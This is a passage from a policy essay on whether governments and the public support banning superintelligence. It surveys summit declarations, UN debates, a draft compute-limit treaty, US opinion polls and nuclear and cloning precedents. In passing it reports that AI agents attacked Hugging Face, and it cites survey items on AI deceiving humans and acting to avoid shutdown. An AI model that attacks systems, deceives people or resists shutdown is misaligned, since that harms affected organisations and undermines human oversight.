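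### Why governments decline to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. According to the Law Gazette, the US government gave no official reason, but Vance had just attacked heavy regulation in his summit speech. CSIS reports that the Americans also disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

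Neither refusal amounts to approval of superintelligence. Judging by its stated reasons, Britain wanted the text to include more about danger. Those may not have been its only reasons, since a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is hardly clearer about governance. The Trump administration also endorsed that declaration, so it will evidently sign a multilateral text if it contains no binding commitments.

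France also stayed out of one initiative without opposing its aims. It did not sign other leaders' September 2026 call for control of advanced AI, but seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron got governments and companies to back a similar appeal of his own.

### Control without a slowdown

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the September call at the UN General Assembly, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

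These leaders asked for much more than the Bletchley signatories had. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. In May 2024, ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds within a year, but these leaders did not say what the thresholds should be, so the norm had hardly become more specific.

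The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb said he and Støre were not approaching AI as prophets of doom. He was most worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems. Nine days earlier Amodei, the head of an AI company, had gone further than the 21 governments by calling for a slowdown.

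Stubb may simply have been practical, since he wants the United States and China to join and neither would be likely to sign a demand to slow down. He favours a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but left its form open because some governments distrust the UN. A leader who privately wanted superintelligence banned might have made the same compromises, so the text is only weak evidence of what its signatories believe.

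Macron's appeal of 9 November was similarly limited. Companies promised to disclose known risks and to have ways to interrupt their models, and evaluators would test for loss of control as well as misuse, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Seven companies signed, including Microsoft and OpenAI, which have both named superintelligence as a goal and could sign without giving it up.

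### The red-lines campaign

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched a year earlier, had asked governments for something firmer. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched it in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI should never be allowed, and on how to enforce the agreement. The signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, who can no longer commit their countries to anything. Their support shows that the idea is respectable among eminent people, but not how many governments share it.

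Some senior UN officials have taken up the idea. In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk pressed for red lines, independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But governments seem very unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. On 23 November, less than six weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop a framework within the next year for managing AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

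Guterres was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit's closing appeal urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, may have stressed the parts that suit Beijing, but those demands also resemble what countries endorsed in New Delhi.

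Even an agreement on red lines might not restrict superintelligence. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for instance, would still let a company build a superintelligence that refused to help make them. That ban would be fairly easy to support, because treaties already prohibit these weapons and the harm they would do is obvious.

A ban on systems that humans cannot shut down would come much closer to prohibiting superintelligence and, like Xi's principle of human control, might rule out building it at all. A developer could still accept the rule and insist that humans could shut down its own system. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the developer would be disputing how the norm applied, and inspectors could not easily settle that dispute before the system existed.

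### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

In 2025 the UN General Assembly also set up two permanent bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others meet to discuss AI. Neither can make binding rules. The panel asked for stronger protections after the Hugging Face attack, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026).

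Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the panel's co-chair, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "the dangers are real and imminent". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the same meeting, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Amodei said that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if people managed it poorly. He suggested the Council start with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models, and evaluation methods that keep up with the models.

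Altman argued that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions, instead of "labs in San Francisco alone". He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", Legit.ng reported. His warning is a good objection to the argument that a company must build superintelligence before someone worse does, though Altman used a version of that argument when he proposed OpenAI.

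Delangue disagreed with the emphasis on danger and criticised "fear-based narratives". He thought the biggest risk was that a few companies and countries would hold most of the power. Although the July attack on his company gave him more reason than most to fear AI agents, he concluded that defenders need open models too.

The governments disagreed mainly about who should make the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and ways to respond to emergencies across borders. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said countries should develop their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

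Trump's objection was partly to the forum, as it had been in Paris, but he also said he wanted to encourage AI and "not rein it in". This approval of rapid development is stronger evidence against an emerging norm than a refusal to sign would be. However, he was talking about the AI industry, which he compared to the Industrial Revolution, and did not defend superintelligence in particular.

None of the governments quoted in these reports criticised Altman or Amodei for what their companies are trying to build. The Council also hears from people whose conduct it dislikes, so an invitation alone is weak evidence of esteem. But the next day Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg were guests at a White House dinner for Trump and Xi, and neither president showed any sign of thinking less of them for pursuing superintelligence.

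### A treaty without a sponsor

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, have written the kind of agreement that governments have avoided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training new AI models with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

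The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. The researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same computing power. For the second reason, they would also restrict research into those methods.

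They propose to enforce the limit through the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows what that would achieve. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the time that 16 chips need to reach the upper limit is

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

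The same chips would reach the lower limit of 10²² in about 18 days. So a small hidden cluster could evade monitoring, but it could not quickly train a prohibited model without much more efficient methods.

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers, the draft would let nobody build a superintelligence. The United States and China would still be privileged as the first members of the council that governs the agreement, but they would have to halt their own companies' most advanced work. The researchers admit that the United States would lose its lead. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

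No state is known to have sponsored the draft, and the researchers themselves write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Governments that adopted it might do so purely out of fear of an accident, since the prohibition would end once developers could build a superintelligence safely.

### Has any government asked for a ban?

No government asked for a ban on superintelligence in any of the four summit declarations, and none is reported to have done so in the September call or at the Security Council. A minister from a small country could have asked for one without attracting much attention, but a ban has far less government support than testing and oversight. The 21 countries behind the September call are about 11% of the UN's members, and they did not even ask for a slowdown.

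States without nuclear weapons pressed for a ban on using them, but countries without leading AI laboratories have so far mostly asked for a say in the rules and a share of the technology. They may expect to benefit from AI, as they never did from other countries' nuclear weapons. If so, a proposal for a ban from one of these countries would be unusually good evidence of disapproval, because its government would be giving up benefits it had hoped to share.

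## How much public support is there for banning superintelligence?

No government is known to have proposed a ban on superintelligence, but many people say they would support one. About two-thirds of Americans would forbid it at least until someone shows that it is safe, and roughly three in ten say nobody should ever build it. The figures vary widely, mainly because polls offer different choices.

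### What the pollsters asked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, reported in its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Interviewers from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette first defined "superhuman AI" as AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Of the respondents, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, about 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was controllable and safe, and 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

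In September 2026, Data for Progress polled likely voters on a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with 63% support among Republicans.

The research firm Public First polled people for Politico on whether to pause AI development or continue it. In the United States, 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Ukrainian-language outlet Irtafax reports similar results from Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain.

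Two other September polls included a slowdown as an option. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll conducted with YouGov, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

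A study Bryson Gillette published shortly before the November midterm elections found that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Pollster | Sponsor | Date | Sample | Choice offered (pollster's words in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | FLI | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI: never; only once controllable and safe; normal business processes; "as quickly as possible" | 30% never; about 34% only once safe; 16% for the last two combined |
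| Data for Progress | None named | Published September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Public First | Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause AI development, or continue it for its benefits | Pause 45–51%; continue 31–40% |
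| YouGov | CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Pace of AI development, including slowing and stopping | Slow down; very few want to stop completely |
| Quinnipiac University | Itself | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Four options for AI companies, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop; 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette | None named | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Support or oppose companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

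### Why 68% and 48% need not conflict

The Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a pause, had 68% support in the Data for Progress poll, while 48% chose a pause in Politico's poll. Undecided people explain some of this 20-point gap. They made up 22% of Politico's American sample but only about 7% of the voters in the Data for Progress poll. Without them, support was 48 / (48 + 31) ≈ 61% for the pause and 68 / (68 + 25) ≈ 73% for the bill, a gap of 12 points.

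The answer choices could easily account for the rest. Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against the argument that development should continue because more powerful models would greatly benefit humanity. Politico's pause also had no stated end, whereas the bill's lasts until the new regulator has its rules in place. According to Irtafax, choosing that poll's pause also meant agreeing that AI is already advanced enough. Someone who was simply happy with today's chatbots could choose that answer, and someone who feared superintelligence but hoped for better medical AI might not.

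Also, when a poll offers only a pause or continued development, people who want a slowdown have to pick one of the two. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 30% wanted to stop and 47% to slow down. If 38% of those who wanted to slow down had picked a pause instead, total support for a pause would have been 30 + 0.38 × 47 ≈ 48%, the same as in Politico's poll. So 48% support for a pause is compatible with less than a third of Americans preferring a pause to a slowdown.

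In the FLI survey, 30% wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI and another 34% wanted a ban until someone proved it safe. Faced with a bill they could only support or oppose, most people in the second group would probably support it, because it is closer to their view than having no new law. The two groups add up to 64%, close to the 68% in the Data for Progress poll. Opinion therefore need not have changed since 2025 to produce the 68%, which probably overstates how many people want the ban to be permanent.

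Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* might also ban more than its supporters had in mind. It defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches humans across a broad range of tasks, so it would forbid AGI as well.

### Agreement bias and sponsors

People tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, a habit called agreement bias. The FLI survey contains a good example, in which people rated several approaches to developing advanced AI separately. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Their answers could be consistent if they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. The answers from people who work in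 AI are harder to explain, because more than half supported unrestricted development even though heavily regulated development was their most popular choice.

Earlier questions in a poll can also influence answers to later ones. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) lists a question about whether AI could soon help people develop chemical or nuclear weapons, followed by one about whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Respondents who said yes to the first question would find it awkward to then oppose the safety requirement.

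Poll sponsors can get very different impressions of the public through their choice of questions, without falsifying anything. In November 2025, the technology industry group TechNet polled 1,978 voters and found that 75% wanted a single national AI policy (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). Seven months later, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it had tested (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). A single national policy would probably override state laws, but describing it that way makes it sound like a loss instead of a simplification.

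FLI and the AI Policy Institute both want stricter rules, so their results deserve some suspicion, but pollsters without a stake also find large majorities for caution. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% preferred faster breakthroughs with some mistakes. FLI's finding that 73% support heavy regulation looks in line with these figures.

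The evidence on support for a ban comes more from groups with a stake in the issue. FLI paid for the only survey in the table that separates a permanent ban on superintelligence from a conditional one. CBS News found very little support for stopping AI completely, but it did not ask specifically about superintelligence, so its result does not contradict FLI's 30%.

### Would people change their minds if they knew more?

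Hardly anyone thinks about superintelligence often enough to have a settled view of it, and people may overestimate what they know about AI. In March 2025, 67% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is, according to CBS News (2025). In a survey for FLI, Bryson Gillette instead tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI could already do, and sorted them by how many they got right.

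| Knowledge of what AI can do | Share of sample | Superhuman AI: never, or only once safe | Superhuman AI: normal business or as quickly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate (8–11 correct) | 61% | 64% | 15% |
| Low (0–7 correct) | 15% | 49% | 23% |

The people who did best on the test were the most opposed, so the opposition does not seem to come from ignorance. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, so people who follow warnings about AI would have scored higher. The survey's other measures of familiarity showed the opposite pattern. People who called themselves advanced or expert and people who use AI every day were more willing to let companies develop it freely. Among the self-described experts, 46% supported unrestricted development.

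More information would therefore probably change some people's minds, though not all in the same direction, and what they learned would matter more than how much they learned.

### Competition with China

Most respondents in the CBS News poll wanted AI to develop more slowly, but most also said the United States must develop it faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too. Otherwise, many of these respondents would have to choose between the two, and the poll can't show which they would choose because it covered them in separate questions.

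When polls force a choice between AI safety and staying ahead of other countries, more people usually choose safety. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an April 2026 Change Research poll, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

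The argument about competition with China does persuade some people. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked respondents the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Afterwards, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. That is a large effect for one argument, although two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option. The argument probably works best on Republicans. In the Politico poll, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

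In June 2026, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% said the United States was more advanced, and a third were not sure, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A warning about losing the lead may not mean much to people who think their country is already behind, though it could also make them more anxious to catch up.

Distrust of China could reduce support for an international ban more than for a domestic one. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A voter may want superintelligence banned everywhere but oppose a treaty because she expects China to cheat.

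### How much do voters care?

The polls in the table record what people say when asked about superintelligence. They do not measure salience, meaning how high AI ranks among voters' concerns. Someone can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be banned and then vote entirely on the price of food, so we have to judge salience from other evidence.

Politicians have an incentive to learn what voters care about, and in 2026 they were more eager to talk about data centres than superintelligence. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that midterm candidates from both parties, including Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, had been quicker to back a pause on building data centres. A Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bills,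 whereas superintelligence does not exist yet.

Extinction also ranks below more familiar worries about AI. In October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac University's headline figure for concern that AI could threaten human survival was much higher, at 73%, but it included people who were only somewhat concerned; 38% were very concerned. In Politico's American sample, 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. Across the three polls, roughly a third of Americans or slightly more take the danger very seriously.

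### Is opposition growing?

Polls that repeat the same question give the best evidence of a trend. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure had risen to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%.

Most of the change therefore came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Amodei called for a slower pace. Neither event seems to have made people more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives. The events may still have made people more afraid of superintelligence, because someone can worry about losing control of AI without expecting it to make their daily life worse.

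Experience with AI has not reassured the public either. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% (Quinnipiac University, 2026), while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University trend tables).

Results from different pollsters are much harder to combine into a trend. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents in 2023 said AI development was too fast. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The share was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (YouGov (2026)) and 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll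 finds* (2026)).

These polls don't show that concern peaked in May. Even the February and October polls, which produced almost the same figure, are not directly comparable, because 16% said they were not sure in Pew's February poll and hardly anyone did in October. Excluding people who were unsure, the share saying "too fast" falls from 75% (63/84) in February to about 65% in October. The question format alone could produce a difference of that size, perhaps because people who might have said "not sure" told the October pollsters that the pace was about right.

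There is no comparable trend yet in support for banning superintelligence. In 2025, Bryson Gillette found that 64% of respondents opposed unconditional development of superhuman AI. In 2026, it found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These figures do not show that opposition fell, because the question, the definition and the type of sample all changed.

### Opposition without disapproval

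Most of these polls measure whether people think AI is dangerous or what they want the government to do about it, not whether they think building superintelligence is wrong. The 34% in the FLI survey who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe were objecting to the danger. The 30% who answered "never" are more likely to think building it is wrong, because they turned down an option that required proof of safety, but some of them may have doubted that anyone could prove it safe.

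Bryson Gillette's 2026 question comes closer, because it asked whether people opposed companies building superintelligence. Some of the 58% may have objected more to the companies than to superintelligence. In FLI's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations and government regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and technology companies came fourth. This preference is closer to the idea that the builders have no right to impose the danger, but it would still let a government authorise the same project.

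In September, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This probably reflects worries about jobs, privacy and wealth as much as superintelligence. Distrust of businesses' use of AI is also not new. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024.

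Pollsters could test for stigma more directly by asking people how they would feel if their daughter took a job building superintelligence, and comparing the answers with those for a job in medical AI. They could also ask whether a company that builds superintelligence safely would deserve admiration. If most people said they would be ashamed of their daughter and would not admire the company, fear of an accident could not explain their answers.

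The table also leaves out most of the world. Politico's poll covered six countries in Europe and North America, and the other five polls covered only the United States. None shows whether people in China, India or Brazil would support a ban. This gap is serious, especially for China, because Americans' opinions are a poor guide to what Chinese citizens would accept. Polls in China would also be hard to interpret if people were reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes.

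In the United States, many people who want superintelligence banned expect it to be developed anyway. In the FLI survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% expected something to prevent it. Since 64% wanted it banned permanently or until proven safe, at least 31% of respondents must have wanted a ban and still expected the technology to be developed. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to AI, was similarly resigned. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told the Associated Press.

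## Can public support found a norm if governments and companies do not take it up?

At least 31% of the Americans in the FLI survey wanted superintelligence banned but still expected someone to build it. They were in effect predicting that public support for a ban would not be enough, and past cases mostly support that prediction. Large majorities have changed how leaders talked about nuclear weapons, and perhaps what they negotiated, without persuading any nuclear power to stop building them. Human cloning became unacceptable almost at once, but scientists and governments opposed it along with the public.

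### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York for disarmament in June 1982. Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010) reports that ten states held referendums on a freeze that autumn and nine approved it. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, with 20% opposed. Data for Progress found similar figures for the Sanders–Casar bill, with 68% in support and 25% opposed.

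The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze in October. A year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won about 59% of the vote and 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. If 72% of voters supported the freeze, as in the 1983 poll, then at least 31% of voters (72 + 59 − 100) supported it and voted for Reagan.

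The movement probably affected Reagan. In April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. Wittner gives the campaigners much of the credit, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains the treaty at least as well. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons in the meantime. The campaign may have strengthened the taboo on using nuclear weapons, but it did not make building more of them disreputable.

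### A ban treaty without the nuclear powers

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. More than 70 states, over a third of the UN's members, had joined by late 2025. That is roughly where Finnemore and Sikkink place a norm's tipping point, but the critical states have stayed out, including all nine nuclear-armed states and every member of NATO.

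Some NATO governments went against their own citizens' wishes by staying out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In a 2018 YouGov poll commissioned by ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty, between 66% and 72% of people in each of Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted their government to sign. All four countries are widely believed to host American nuclear weapons. More than 45,000 people in the Netherlands signed a petition for a ban, and parliament took it up. The Netherlands then became the only NATO member to join the negotiations, where it cast the only vote against the treaty.

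Leaders can also talk the public out of its support. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) found that about 65% of Americans favoured joining the treaty, but that support fell among people who had read the US government's objections. Few Americans have heard a president argue at length against banning superintelligence, so polls on a ban may measure opinion before people have heard most of the counterarguments.

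The treaty had some influence in countries that rejected it. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, partly because of the treaty. So companies can lose some investors over a norm before their own governments accept it. The manufacturers kept making the weapons because their main customers were governments that wanted them.

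### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people. Nineteen European countries signed a ban in January 1998. In 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. No poll on superintelligence has measured disapproval as directly.

The US Congress never enacted a law against human cloning, although Miller thought such laws had passed easily. The House voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to also prohibit cloning embryos for research. Because of the same disagreement, the UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly the sheep, campaigned against cloning humans, and a scientist who tried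 it would have faced contempt from colleagues as well as the public.

Human cloning was also easy to give up. Producing Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, so trying to clone people would have been reckless. No army needed human clones, and few companies expected to profit from them. If superintelligence promised as little military or commercial value, governments and companies would probably have joined the public by now in supporting a norm against it.

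### Do citizens or leaders uphold nuclear restraint?

Even the nuclear taboo may depend less on the public than its history suggests. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria. Respondents read a military assessment comparing a nuclear strike on the site with a conventional one, each expected to kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied how likely the conventional strike was to work.

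*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) updated Truman's 1945 decision to use the atomic bomb. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can push on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

| Study | Choice | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
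|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Nuclear 90% likely to succeed, conventional 90% | 19% |
| 2013 | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| 2013 | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| 2017 | Bomb kills 100,000 Iranian civilians | 56% |
| 2017 | Bomb kills 2 million Iranian civilians | 48% |

In both versions of the Iran scenario, about 59% said they would approve if the president had used the bomb. If most Americans regarded first use as unthinkable, a better chance of success should have made little difference. Those who opposed the strike in Syria mainly feared that other countries would follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

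One reply is that the scenarios offer few ways out. When Sagan and Valentino added a diplomatic settlement, support for the bomb dropped to about four in ten. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reran the Iran survey in *The Stopping Power of Norms* and found less support when they prompted people to think about law or ethics. Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found less support when people read vivid details of what the bomb would do. A real president would hear from lawyers and see photographs, as Truman did. But these replies make the public's restraint depend on what someone tells it, so it depends a good deal on leaders.

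*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of American war games to study leaders themselves. The officials who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. In Tannenwald's history, public protest helped to create the taboo against using them while American leaders resisted it. If the surveys are right, leaders have since come to uphold the taboo more reliably than the public does. A norm can evidently start with the public, but it would be much less secure if leaders never adopted it.

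The public already wants more restraint on superintelligence than its leaders do. The nuclear surveys give reason to doubt that this preference is firm, because they show that support for restraint falls as the sacrifice it requires grows. A voter who favours a ban might abandon it if she heard that China was six months from building superintelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It defines neither threshold. The second condition is more unusual because it would still apply after scientists had agreed that the technology was safe. It implies that the builders need the public's permission, which is close to the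 belief that could turn fear into stigma.

The list of supporters is mixed enough that a critic would find it hard to dismiss them all as one faction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, also signed.

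The signatories disagree about what they are objecting to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous and unnecessary. His is one of the clearest moral condemnations of the goal by a prominent person, but he was one signatory among hundreds.

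Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but his own survey doesn't support this. In it, 5% backed unregulated development, but 16% would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business or as quickly as possible.

The statement made a ban respectable to discuss, but few of its signatories can act on the demand. Mullen, Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson had all left office, and none of the prominent signatories heads a leading AI company. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that the White House was far from sharing their view. Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

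### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Eleven months later, on 3 September 2026, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to ask for this. The bill includes neither of the statement's conditions for lifting a ban, so evidence and public approval could not end it without a new law.

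In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill's sponsors noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. This use of the companies' own words against them resembles the rhetorical entrapment that Tannenwald saw in the disarmament talks.

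Under the sponsors' summary, the ban would have covered AI that merely matched humans. The bill they unveiled on 23 September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This threshold is still low. If "human" means the median human, the ban would cover much of what DeepMind's researchers call AGI.

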